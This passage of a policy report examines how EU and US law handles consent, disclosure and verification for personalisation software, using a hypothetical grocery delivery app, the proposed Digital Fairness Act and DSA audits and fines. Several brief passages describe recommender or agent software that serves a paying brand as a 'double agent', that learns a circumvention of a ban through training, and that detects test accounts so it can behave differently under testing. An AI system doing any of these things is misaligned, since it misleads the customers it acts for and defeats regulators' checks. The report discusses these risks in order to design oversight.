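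These people were answering much the same question about similar cookies, so a high consent rate mostly reflects the banner's design. An operator that reports "94 percent of our customers agreed to personalisation" reveals almost nothing about what customers want unless it also shows the screen on which they agreed. A law that relies on consent therefore has to regulate that screen, for instance by requiring that "no" be as easy to press as "yes".

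### The DETOUR Act and experiments on users

Platforms learn which banner gets the most consent by testing banners on their users. In 2019 the US senators Mark Warner and Deb Fischer proposed regulating such tests with the Deceptive Experiences To Online Users Reduction Act, or DETOUR Act. The bill would have required online services with more than 100 million users in any 30-day period to get informed consent before sorting users into groups for behavioural or psychological experiments. Agreeing to general terms of service would not have counted as consent.

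The bill combined consent with disclosure. At least every 90 days, a platform would have had to tell users about any experiments on them that aimed to promote engagement or "product conversion" (getting people to buy). It would also have had to tell the public and set up an independent board to review its experiments. This is one of the few American proposals under which individuals would have learned what a company was trying to achieve with them, through a message such as "in March you were part of a test to make you order more often". Senators reintroduced the bill in 2021 and 2023, but neither chamber passed it.

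A consent rule of this kind could also bias useful experiments. The delivery app had to offer morning slots at random to find out that villagers want them. If the operator had needed consent and only keen customers had agreed, it would have learned only what keen customers want. The holdout experiments in *Better Feeds* would have the same problem if heavy users and minors refused more often than others. Moving a slot up a list is far less serious than testing how much a person will pay. A better rule would require consent for experiments that can cost people money or harm them, and notice with an opt-out for the rest.

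### The EU's proposed Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), proposed on 11 November, uses almost all of these designs. It would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 with a regulation, which binds firms without national legislation, and add a chapter on digital practices. It would cover trade with consumers online and offline. The European Parliament and the member states' governments still have to agree on a text, and the rules would start to apply 12 months after the law enters into force.

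Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that Article 3(3) confirms that continuing to use a service is a "transactional decision". This matters for anyone whose objective is time spent, because consumer law could then apply to software that keeps people scrolling even if they buy nothing.

#### Article 10: manipulative interfaces

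Article 10 would ban interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that the DSA's similar ban covers only online platforms and leaves out practices that consumer and data protection law already regulate. Article 10 would cover every trader with an online interface, so the delivery app would fall under it even if the operator sold only its own groceries. Unlike the AI Act's ban on manipulative techniques, Article 10 would not require significant harm.

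An annex lists practices that are unfair in all circumstances. According to Dolejš, in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, it has 62 entries, ten of which concern deceptive design. They include creating a false impression of scarcity and presenting a refusal as the wrong choice. The Commission could add more digital practices without a new law. Sibony and colleagues welcome that power but would extend it to the whole list, since unfair practices also arise offline.

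The general ban is harder to apply than the list. When the app shows only 6 of its 20 free slots, it says nothing false, and customers may like having fewer to choose from. Whether this materially distorts their behaviour depends on which slots the app leaves out and what customers would have chosen if they had seen all 20.

#### Articles 12 and 13: profiled advertising and prices

Article 12 would ban advertising based on profiling when the trader knows "with reasonable certainty" that the consumer is a minor, or when the profiling uses sensitive data, such as facts about health or religion. Platforms that the DSA already restricts in this way would be exempt. Article 13 would ban profiling-based prices that are reasonably likely to cause harm, if the trader knows with the same certainty that the consumer is a minor or vulnerable.

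Neither article requires traders to collect more data to find out who is vulnerable. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the bans are narrower than the headlines suggest, and the Commission's preferred option had included a broader ban on advertising that exploits vulnerabilities. Profiled advertising would stay legal for most adults. Stroebele Romero (2026), in *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will*, quotes a Commission official calling it a "lawful business model".

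In APA-OTS's *Digital Fairness Act stellt Handel vor rechtlichen Systemwechsel* (2026), bevh, the German online retailers' association, complains that traders will have to prove they did not know that an advertising audience included vulnerable customers, and that it is unclear how they could know this with enough certainty. The clause on collecting data answers part of that complaint but creates another problem, because an operator is safest if it avoids finding out whom its prices hurt.

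The definition of vulnerability would change too. It would cover disability, age, credulity, and any misfortune or circumstance grave enough to impair a person's judgement. Sibony and colleagues approve of taking personal circumstances into account. But Article 13 would probably not help the villager who pays €4 because no other shop delivers, since that person's judgement is not impaired.

#### Article 17: an off switch for addictive features

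Article 17 concerns features that can encourage compulsive or excessive use, such as autoplay, endless scrolling, streaks and some interactions with AI. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) note in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that this proposal and the KIDS Act, which the Commission presented in September, are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. The KIDS Act would ban such features for children. For adults, Article 17 mainly requires traders to provide an off switch.

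Many had hoped for more, including the campaign group EDRi, which asked in *Breaking the Extractive Digital Business Model* (February 2026) that features encouraging people to spend time or money stay off until users explicitly choose them. As late as April, an opinion column in the Miami Herald described a draft that would turn engagement features off by default.

The Commission considered that option. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), who advises EDRi on policy, reports in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that the impact assessment rejected it partly out of concern about disrupting business models and consumers' experience. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for digital policy, gave another reason. She said that addictive design can harm adults too, but that many adults like these features, such as streaks in exercise or language-learning apps. The switch would have to be "very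 visible".

Virkkunen's example supports a narrower conclusion than the one the Commission drew. Many people may well want a streak in a language app, and without it they could lose a habit they value, but this does not show that many people want videos to start by themselves. As with the delivery app's points, the right default for a feature depends on how many users want it and how much harm each kind of mistake does, so streaks could start on and autoplay could start off, although the proposal treats them alike.

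Domínguez de Olazábal cites the Commission's own consultation against it, in which 58 percent of the respondents who supported EU action on addictive design favoured letting consumers opt in to such features. The figure undermines any claim that supporters of regulation were content with an off switch. It doesn't establish what the public wants, because it leaves out the other respondents and people who answer EU consultations are not typical users.

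Members of the European Parliament have also attacked the opt-out. Stroebele Romero quotes the Social Democrat Katarina Barley, who wants the features off by default and says shifting responsibility to users is not enough. Kim van Sparrentak, who will negotiate the law for the Greens, predicts another "stupid cookie banner" and says the technology companies had asked for exactly this opt-out. Domínguez de Olazábal expects that irritation with the settings will then be used as an argument for weakening the law.

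The banner experiments partly support these fears. Design can raise or lower consent by 20 points or more, and a firm that earns money from autoplay will not make the switch attractive. But if the switch is in a fixed place and the choice lasts, as the Amsterdam court required of Meta, people can set it once instead of answering a question on every website, so it need not become a nuisance.

The Commission's case against TikTok gives a stronger reason for doubt. In preliminary findings in February 2026, it said that infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and a highly personalised recommender system made TikTok addictive, in breach of the DSA. TikTok already had tools for limiting screen time, but the Commission considered them ineffective, partly because users can easily dismiss them. It criticised TikTok's recommender system again less than a week before presenting the new proposal.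 EDRi asks why similar practices elsewhere in the digital economy should escape equally clear rules.

ITIF (2026), an American think tank, rejects the whole category. It argues that social media addiction is not a recognised disorder, that no clinical evidence shows these features to cause addiction, and that "excessive" use could also describe reading a gripping book. This counts against a ban based on a medical claim, but an off switch doesn't need that justification, because people can dislike autoplay without being ill. The argument is a bigger problem for the Commission when it decides which features need a switch, because "compulsive" and "excessive" both require a threshold that nobody has set.

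#### Articles 26 and 27: shopping agents

Article 26 covers software that can make decisions with legal effects for its user, such as purchases, without human intervention. Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), by two William Fry lawyers, says the article applies to independent agents and to a retailer's own shopping assistant. Dolejš adds that, on one law firm's reading, simple tools with fixed rules could also count.

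On first use, consumers would have to choose how much the agent may do alone. They could confirm every contract, confirm only those that meet criteria they set, such as purchases above a certain price, or let the agent buy without asking. They could change their choice at any time. This opt-in has no default, which makes it the purest consent rule in the proposal. Article 27 would relax some information duties when software acts for both buyer and seller.

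Even a fully autonomous agent must sometimes ask for consent. If the agent's provider is paid for proposing a contract, or has a conflict of interest with the merchant, Article 26(4)(b) requires the agent to disclose this and get the consumer's confirmation. The aim is to prevent "double agents". Suppose a customer lets an independent agent reorder groceries, and a soya brand pays the agent's provider 30 cents a carton. The agent must disclose the payment and get the customer's confirmation each time it proposes that brand, while an agent funded by subscriptions could buy without asking. Christoph Busch, a law professor at Osnabrück whose work the Commission's impact assessment cites, calls these the most innovative rules in the proposal.

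The clause is harder to apply to the delivery app's own assistant. The app earns more on soya than on oat milk, even without any outside payment. The recitals mention a merchant's preferences for certain products, which suggests that steering customers towards the higher margin could count as a conflict. If so, the assistant would have a conflict in nearly every purchase and could hardly ever act without the customer's confirmation. Customers who had to confirm each purchase might soon press "yes" automatically, as they do on cookie banners.

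#### Fines, and the industry's response

Any breach of the new digital chapter would automatically be an unfair practice, and Article 29 would ban conduct that undermines compliance with the chapter. For infringements across much of the EU, the Commission could investigate directly and fine a firm up to 6 percent of its worldwide turnover. When national authorities handle a coordinated case, the maximum fine must be at least 4 percent of turnover in the countries concerned. For a firm with a turnover of €500 million worldwide and €200 million in the affected countries, the Commission's maximum would be €30 million and the national maximum at least €8 million.

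Retailers prefer better enforcement to new duties. In EUbusiness' *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), three European retail associations ask lawmakers to focus on genuine gaps and spare firms that already comply. The technology industry had opposed the law from the start. DIGITALEUROPE's *Digital fairness* (2025) argued that it would only duplicate existing rules, and EPC's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth* reports that Apple, Google and TikTok made much the same argument in the consultation.

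Domínguez de Olazábal concedes that existing law often prohibits deceptive design already, but argues that the practices spread anyway because regulators had to establish unfairness through complex legal assessments. For the ten listed practices, this answers the charge of duplication, because regulators would no longer have to argue about unfairness. It is a much weaker defense of Article 10's general ban, under which regulators would still have to make that argument in each case. The Commission's impact assessment estimates that the measures could prevent €13.7 billion a year in harm to consumers, including the value of lost time.

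Before the proposal appeared, Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, traced manipulative and addictive design to business models that depend on engagement and to firms' advantage over consumers in power and information. If they are right, an off switch for each feature doesn't address the cause, because the objective that produced the feature stays in place.

#### Does the proposal require operators to disclose objectives?

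The Commission's explanatory memorandum lists the subjects of the new rules: dark patterns, influencer marketing, unfair personalisation, practices that maximise spending, addictive design, prices and fairness in contracts. Objectives and training data are not on the list. The proposal's best-known disclosure duties are narrower, requiring influencers to label advertisements, games to show what virtual currency costs in real money, and agents to reveal payments and conflicts of interest.

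The duty on agents comes closest to disclosing an objective, because it reveals an incentive. A customer who learns that a brand pays the agent can guess that the agent favours that brand. But an operator could comply without publishing any formula or saying which records the agent learned from. Article 17 would require the feeds it covers to have an off switch for autoplay, but not to state that their software maximises viewing time.

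### Can consent be informed if the objective is secret?

Consent can often be legally valid even if the operator doesn't disclose what its system is designed to increase. The GDPR's recitals say that people must know at least who controls their data and for what purposes. European data protection authorities warned in 2013 that a phrase such as "improving users' experience" is usually too vague to count as a purpose. "To choose which delivery slots we show you first" is specific enough, though it doesn't reveal what the choice is meant to increase.

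Whether a customer should consent to personalisation can depend on an objective the operator hasn't disclosed. Suppose a personalised list of slots saves a customer five minutes per order, which the customer values at €1. If the software maximises satisfaction, the customer gains €1 by agreeing. If it maximises profit and steers the customer to slots that cost €2 more, the customer loses €1 overall. The data, the stated purpose and the consent button are the same in both cases, so the customer can't use them to tell which objective applies.

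A customer who agrees to personalisation is accepting a long series of future decisions that the operator will make out of sight, so the operator's motives matter. An operator could object that people make deals all the time without knowing the other side's motives, but someone who buys bread can see the bread and the price. Agreeing to personalisation is more like hiring a financial adviser, whose commission from a fund matters because the client cannot check each recommendation. The Commission accepts this reasoning for shopping agents, and it applies equally to software that decides which slots a shopper can see.

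A customer needs the team metric or the value model to know how an operator pursues profit. One operator may do it by keeping customers happy for years, and another by hiding cheap slots tonight. This answers the more difficult objection that everybody already knows companies want profit.

Disclosing the objective is necessary for informed consent to this kind of software but not sufficient, because even a clear statement may fail to inform people, as the OECD's experiments with price notices suggest. If the operator changes from maximising kept products to maximising profit, earlier consent was for a different objective, and the operator should ask again. Routine retraining for the same objective does not require new consent.

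### What disclosure adds to a ban

If the law bans a practice, disclosing it to customers doesn't make it legal. A false message that only two van slots are left is still false if the terms and conditions mention it. When the law bans a specific act like this, disclosing the system's objective adds little, because a regulator can check the message against the number of vans.

Other bans depend on facts inside the software. To enforce Article 13, an authority has to show that the delivery app's operator knew with reasonable certainty that a customer was vulnerable. The price score has no label for vulnerability. But if the training data included missed payments or purchases of discounted baby food, and the app charged those customers more, the authority would have grounds to ask what the operator knew. A description of the training data therefore makes a ban like this enforceable, although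 it is useful mainly to regulators.

Disclosure also helps regulators predict what will replace a banned practice. Suppose the app's software can raise profit by 30 cents per order with false scarcity, by 25 cents with a countdown to a discount's end, and by 5 cents with better substitutes. If false scarcity is banned, software that maximises profit will switch to the countdown, which customers may like no better. A regulator that knows the objective can look for that switch, rather than wait for complaints as it would have to with only a list of banned designs. Article 29 would let the regulator act against deliberate circumvention, but if the software finds the countdown through training, the circumvention may not be deliberate.

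### Choices for the delivery app

No single design suits everything the app does.

| Practice | Suitable design | Why |
|---|---|---|
| "Only 2 slots left", when there are 14 | Prohibition | No customer who understood it would agree |
| Ordering slots by past orders | Opt-out above the list, with every free slot one tap away | Many customers benefit, and they can easily check what they missed |
| Accepting substitutes | Ask once, with neither answer ticked | Preferences differ, and a wrong guess costs money |
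| Points for weekly orders | Off by default, unless a survey shows that most customers want them | The app profits from purchases that people may not need |
| Personalised delivery fee | Opt-in, with a standard fee for those who refuse | It can cost the customer money on every order |
| Testing slot positions | Notice and opt-out | The risk is small, and the results can help customers |
| Testing prices | Opt-in | Some participants pay more than others for the same thing |
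| Reordering without confirmation | Opt-in with a price limit, and a pause when someone pays for the suggestion | The agent spends the customer's money |

For the order of the slots, the text beside the switch could read:

> We use your past orders to decide which slots come first, and we put the ones that raise our profit at the top. If you switch this off, you will see every free slot in order of time. We will remember your choice.

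The app should not keep asking customers to reconsider after they have switched off adaptation. The Digital Fairness Act would impose an outright ban on repeated attempts to reverse a decision.

The delivery fee needs an actual question:

> May we use your past orders to set your delivery fee? We would do this to raise our profit. For this slot, your fee would be €4 if you agree and €2.50 if you don't.

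Few customers would agree to a personalised price unless it was below the standard €2.50, so requiring informed consent would turn personalised pricing into a system of discounts. The operator could respond by raising the standard fee to €4 and offering nearly everyone a "discount" from it, which would bring back the old prices with customers' consent. An opt-in rule for prices therefore also needs a limit on the standard fee, such as the average that all customers paid for comparable slots in the previous month.

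## How to check that a disclosure is true

The delivery app's operator has made many factual claims, including that other customers pay between €1 and €4 for a slot, that it subtracts €5 times the chance of regret, and that it judges a team by refund requests. Any of these could be false because the operator lied or because an engineer changed a setting and told nobody. Outsiders could disprove some of the claims with a few phones, but only someone with the operator's records can test the others.

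### Reading the statement against the screen

The easiest check is to open the app and see whether the statement exists, whether the notice appears beside the fee, and whether the off switch is where the operator says it is. Fabbri (2026), in *User Empowerment in the Digital Services Act*, notes that Facebook's page on the main parameters of its notification recommender appeared blank before an update in March 2025, which anyone who opened it could have noticed. Bits of Freedom's case against Meta concerned feeds that kept switching back to profiling, which any user could also observe.

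Reading the disclosures can also expose contradictions, for example if the app states one objective to shopping agents and another to people. But reading cannot show whether a parameter, listed or unlisted, affects the ranking. To find that out, someone has to vary the parameter and see whether the ranking changes.

### Test accounts

Researchers can set up test accounts, which they control, for invented customers. They create two groups of accounts that differ in one characteristic and compare what the software shows each group. Because the researchers assign that characteristic themselves, a difference too large to be chance was probably caused by it.

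In *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings*, Datta, Tschantz and Datta (2015) used simulated users to check Google's Ad Settings page, which let people see and edit what Google had inferred about them. After simulated users visited websites about substance abuse, the ads they received changed but the settings page did not, so the page did not show everything that influenced the ads. In another experiment, 1,000 simulated users set their gender on the page, half to male and half to female. Ads for a coaching service for highly paid jobs appeared 1,852 times to the male users and 318 times to the female users. The researchers could not tell whether Google, the advertiser or competition from other advertisers had caused the gap.

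In *An Empirical Investigation of Personalization Factors on TikTok* (2022), Boeker and Urman tested several signals that TikTok had said it used: follows, likes, viewing, language and location. All of them influenced the feed. Following an account had the strongest effect, ahead of likes and of how much of a video the user watched. This supports TikTok's list, but it is weaker evidence of how heavily TikTok weights each signal, because the size of each effect depends on how much the test accounts followed, liked and watched.

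Researchers can also pose as business customers. For *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media* (2018), Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues bought ads on Facebook, so they knew which attributes they had targeted. They compared these attributes with the explanation Facebook gave to people who saw the ads. The explanation included at most one attribute, even when the researchers had selected several. A grocer on the delivery marketplace could run a similar test by paying for a better position and checking whether the app discloses the payment to shoppers.

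### How many accounts a test needs

Suppose the delivery app preselects either standard or express delivery for each customer, and express costs more. The operator states, "Your phone type does not affect which option we preselect." A consumer group sets up new accounts on iPhones and Android phones, and draws the addresses, baskets and ordering times for both sets of accounts from the same lists.

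The number of accounts it needs depends on the smallest difference it wants to detect. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of the two groups for which the app preselects express, the number per group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5 percent, which means that if phone type has no effect, the test will wrongly report one 5 percent of the time. The 0.84 sets the power at 80 percent, which is the chance of detecting a difference of the assumed size. To detect 55 percent against 50 percent, the group needs

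n = 7.84 × (0.2475 + 0.25) / 0.05² ≈ 1,560 accounts on each kind of phone.

Telling 60 percent from 50 percent takes a sample of about 385 per group, because doubling the difference cuts the required sample size by roughly three quarters. Detecting a difference of one percentage point would take about 39,200 per group.

Suppose the app preselects express for 858 of the 1,560 iPhone accounts (55 percent) and 780 of the 1,560 Android accounts (50 percent). The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from 1.5 to 8.5 points, which is good evidence that the claim is false. If the iPhone figure is 796 instead, the difference is one point and the interval runs from −2.5 to 4.5. This result is consistent with the claim but doesn't prove it. The consumer group could fairly report that an effect of more than 4.5 points is unlikely.

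Some practical problems can spoil such a test. The app may treat all new customers alike and start personalising only after their fifth order, so the test would not show how it treats regular customers. It may also recognise simulated phones and block them. The group needs to alternate between iPhones and Android phones throughout the day, because the operator might change the software at noon. If the group tests 20 true claims at the 5 percent level, it has a 64 percent chance of at least one false alarm, so it should repeat any surprising test before accusing anyone.

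### Data that users donate

Real customers can give researchers their screenshots, receipts or browsing records. Mozilla's *Does This Button Work?* (Ricks and McCrosky, 2022) used donated data to examine YouTube's user controls. The 22,722 volunteers installed a browser extension that added a button for rejecting a video. Depending on the volunteer's group, pressing the button sent YouTube one of four kinds of feedback or none. Using records of more than 567 million recommendations, the researchers compared how often YouTube kept recommending similar videos to each group.

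| Feedback sent to YouTube | Share of unwanted recommendations it prevented |
|---|---|
| "Don't recommend channel" | 43 percent |
| Removing the video from the watch history | 29 percent |
| "Dislike" | 12 percent |
| "Not interested" | 11 percent |

YouTube replied that it does not intend these controls to filter out whole topics. Whether "Not interested" is a false label therefore depends on what people expect the control to do, but someone reading the label would be unlikely to guess 11 percent.

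Donated data can check an average, as the British Uber drivers' trip records did, or refute a claim about a range. One genuine receipt for €6 would disprove the app's statement that customers in the area pay between €1 and €4 for that slot. Donated data is worse at identifying causes. If the app uses estimated incomes by postcode, and iPhone owners tend to live in richer postcodes, thousands of donated screenshots could show iPhone owners getting express more often even though the operator's claim about phones is true. Test accounts would show whether the phone itself makes a difference, but only donations would show what happens to actual iPhone owners.

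Volunteers are seldom typical customers, and a browser extension cannot collect data from a phone app. Platforms can also obstruct this research. In 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were collecting political ads through volunteers' browsers.

### Why effects are easier to see than objectives

Outside testers can observe what the software does, but different objectives can lead to the same behaviour. If the app preselects express more often on iPhones, it may be maximising profit, or it may have learned that iPhone owners usually choose express and be maximising satisfaction.

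Even if a tester in the olive oil example knew the formula, the margins and the predictions, seeing the app propose substitute B would show only that the weight on regret was above about 4.67. It might be 5 or 50. Real testers don't know the margins or the predictions.

Outside testers can sometimes refute a stated objective. If an operator claims that its app maximises customer satisfaction, but the app keeps choosing the highest-margin product among those that customers rate equally, that is evidence against the claim. Training data are even harder to check from outside, because the app's screens don't show whether the software learned from two years of orders or three.

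### What researchers can request under Article 40

Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers two ways to get data from the largest platforms. One covers public data, such as posts and view counts. The other lets researchers vetted by a national regulator request internal data to study systemic risks, such as harm to minors or elections.

Detailed rules for vetted access took effect on 29 October 2025. Fabbri quotes their examples of what researchers may request, which include:

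- individual users' histories of what they saw and how they reacted;
- data that the platform uses to personalise recommendations;
- results of A/B tests, in which a platform randomly shows people different versions of a feature;
- records of changes to content moderation systems.

A/B test results could reveal a good deal about objectives, because they show what the platform gained and lost from each change it considered. Suppose the delivery app were large enough for Article 40 to apply, and a test found that a new layout earned 10 cents more per order but raised the chance of regret by 4 percentage points. At the published weight of €5 per regret, the added regret counts as a loss of 0.04 × €5 = 20 cents per order, so an operator using that weight would reject the layout. If the operator adopted that layout and a dozen like it, researchers would have strong evidence that it was not using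 the published weight to make decisions.

There is little experience with vetted access so far. KPMG Netherlands' *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) found that platforms had prepared procedures but received no requests for vetted access during the audit period, which ended before the detailed rules took effect. Access to public data has a longer and more contentious history. The European Commission asked platforms about it in *Commission sends requests for information to 17 Very Large Online Platforms* (2024), and it later became one of the grounds for the fine on X.

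### Inspecting code, logs and team metrics

To confirm a disclosed objective, a reviewer must be able to see the settings in use, the training records and the metrics managers use to judge their teams. The code alone is not enough, because the weights may be stored elsewhere, as X's were.

An inspector could recalculate past decisions. For the delivery app, the inspector would pick 300 past substitutions at random, put the recorded predictions and margins into the published formula, and compare the results with what customers saw. If one substitution in every 100 departed from the formula, a sample of 300 would have a 95 percent chance of containing at least one. This sample is far smaller than the 3,120 accounts in the phone test because the inspector can check each decision exactly. The inspector, not the operator, has to choose the sample. The inspector would also be wise to compare some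 of the logs with screenshots from customers, in case the logs are wrong.

Claims about team metrics require different evidence, such as bonus records. If the operator says it judges its substitutions team by refund requests as well as profit, those records should show that someone received a smaller bonus when refund requests rose.

### The first DSA audits

The DSA requires the largest platforms to pay for a yearly outside audit, so auditors have had a chance to check such disclosures. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *From Ambiguity to Accountability* compares how six of them checked compliance with the rules on recommender systems in the first round, which ended in 2024. Article 27 does not fully define "main parameters", so some platforms gave their auditors a definition.

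| Platform | Its definition of "main parameters" | What the auditor examined |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | "broad categories of signals" | Documents and walk-throughs, and whether users' options changed how the recommender performed |
| Pinterest | The criteria "most significant in determining" what it suggests | Documents and code |
| Snap | "Primary factors determining output" | Documents and code, and whether Snap had followed its own approval policies |
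| Google (YouTube) | None | Code, documents, and the recommendations before and after a change of settings |
| Facebook | None | Documents, interviews with managers and one sample change to a recommender |
| X | None | Public and internal documents |

TikTok's definition of main parameters is the easiest to satisfy. Its categories were user information, content information and interaction information. If the delivery app used similarly broad categories, "product information" would cover its profit margin without naming it, and an auditor could truthfully report that the operator had disclosed its main parameters.

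YouTube's auditor tested outputs most thoroughly, by changing the settings and looking at what the system then recommended. TikTok's auditor also concluded that the options worked. The auditors of Pinterest and Snap read code, which is better evidence than a policy document, though Snap's compliance with its own approval policies is weak evidence of what its users see. Facebook's audit appears to have been mostly desk work. X's auditor cut back its planned testing because experts the testing team needed were unavailable.

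Even the YouTube test showed only that the settings affect the recommendations. It did not show whether the parameters YouTube lists are the ones that matter most. The Knight-Georgetown Institute found that the audit reports barely discuss which platform data the auditors used, and it asks whether the auditors looked at weights at all when they judged the parameter lists.

### The second round

KPMG analysed 23 reports from the second round, which platforms published in late 2025. No auditor gave a negative opinion on recommender systems. In the first round, 13 to 25 percent of opinions had been negative, depending on the duty. On the duty to set out the main parameters, 70 percent of opinions were fully positive and 30 percent were positive with comments. In many of these comments, auditors wrote that platforms still gave too little detail about how they weight their parameters.

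This is progress, but a positive audit opinion means only that the platform met the auditor's reading of the law, which may rest on a definition the platform wrote. None of the platforms' internal controls were good enough for auditors to rely on alone. Temu had not published a report by December 2025.

The third round covers 2025 and 2026, and its reports are due about now. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* predicts that this round will be broader, because auditors will also have to examine vetted researchers' access and the codes of conduct that some platforms have signed.

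### Enforcement up to December 2026

The European Commission supervises the largest platforms and can act without waiting for an audit. Article 67 of the DSA, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 4 (Art. 49 — 88) — Implementation, cooperation, penalties and enforcement*, lets it demand information from a platform and from the firm that audited it. KPMG reports that the Commission had sent 58 such requests by January 2026, and that 15 had led to investigations. Recommender systems were the second most common subject, after risk assessment.

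The European Commission's dated list of its actions shows three fines and proceedings against 12 services up to 24 July 2026. It shows no new information requests in 2026, which suggests that the Commission has moved from asking questions to deciding cases.

The first fine was €120 million, against X, on 5 December 2025. ACM's *First fine for non-compliance with the DSA*, from the Dutch regulator, gives three grounds:

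- X's blue checkmark misled users. Pingen (2026), in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*, adds that this paid feature exposed them to scams.
- X's public archive of advertisements was not transparent enough.
- X did not give researchers adequate access to public data.

The European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* reports that X had 60 working days to say what it would do about the checkmark and 90 to remedy the other two breaches. The Commission accepted X's action plan in July 2026. The fine was not based on how X describes its ranking or on the weights it left out of its code.

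X's auditor had given no negative opinion on any individual duty in the second round, though its overall opinion was negative because of the Commission's investigations. The auditor may have examined a different period or declined to judge the disputed duties. Still, the fine would have surprised anyone who had relied on the opinions on individual duties.

The other two fines were for poor handling of risks from illegal products. Temu was fined €200 million in May 2026. It had based its risk assessment on general information about online shopping and had not examined whether its own recommender system amplified illegal products, according to Sarah K (2026) in *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement*. AliExpress was fined €550 million in July, the largest DSA fine at that point, according to Corder (2026) in *EU hits AliExpress with a record 550 million-euro fine*.

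Several other actions in 2026 concerned recommender systems directly.

| Date | Service | Step | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 January | X | New investigation | Grok and X's recommender systems |
| 6 February | TikTok | Preliminary findings | Addictive design, including personalised recommendations |
| 10 July | Facebook and Instagram | Preliminary findings | Addictive design, including personalised recommendations |
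| 26 October | Temu | Accepted action plan | Temu will examine whether its recommender spreads illegal goods |
| 6 November | TikTok | Preliminary findings | "Rabbit holes" of similar videos |

MediaPost's *EU Commission* (2026) covers the July findings. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026) covers the action plan, which gives Temu four months to produce an interim assessment. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* describes a feed that recommends more of whatever a user interacts with, even videos about sadness or body image. The Commission objects to how TikTok assessed and reduced that risk, so TikTok could have broken the law even if it had described the mechanism accurately.

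The Commission has come closest to enforcing recommender transparency in its case against AliExpress. It opened proceedings that covered the subject in March 2024, and in June 2025 it accepted the company's binding commitments to improve. No platform has yet paid a fine for misdescribing its recommender's parameters.

It is hard to tell whether the Commission has found such a falsehood and let it pass. Fabbri criticises the fact that almost none of the relevant legal documents are available, which keeps outsiders from learning what platforms told the Commission. In the case described in the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), which was announced on 3 December and concerned scam advertisements, the Commission combined public evidence, Meta's answers to its requests, and complaints that came through the Irish, Czech and Austrian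 regulators. The same mix would suit a case about a false disclosure, where outside tests would raise the suspicion and internal records would confirm or refute it.

### Checks for the delivery app

The delivery app is too small for the DSA's audits or Article 40 to apply, so its operator would face checks only if it agreed to them or another law required them. The table gives a practical way to disprove each claim.

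| The operator's claim | What could disprove it | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|
| "Other customers in your area pay between €1 and €4" | A receipt for €6 for the same slot | Any group of customers |
| "The type of phone you use does not affect which option we select" | A clear difference between 1,560 accounts on each kind of phone | A consumer group |
| "We subtract €5 times the chance of regret" | Past suggestions that do not fit the formula | An auditor with the logs and settings |
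| "We judge the team by profit and refund requests" | Bonuses that depended on profit alone | An auditor with personnel records |
| "We used two years of customers' orders" | A training record that lists older orders | An auditor or regulator |

Testers should keep most of their accounts unregistered, and the operator's terms should allow this. The operator might offer to register test accounts so that its fraud filters don't block them, but registration would also let the software identify the testers, and it could then treat them differently from other customers. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests for years because their software detected when a test was running and cleaned up the exhaust only then.
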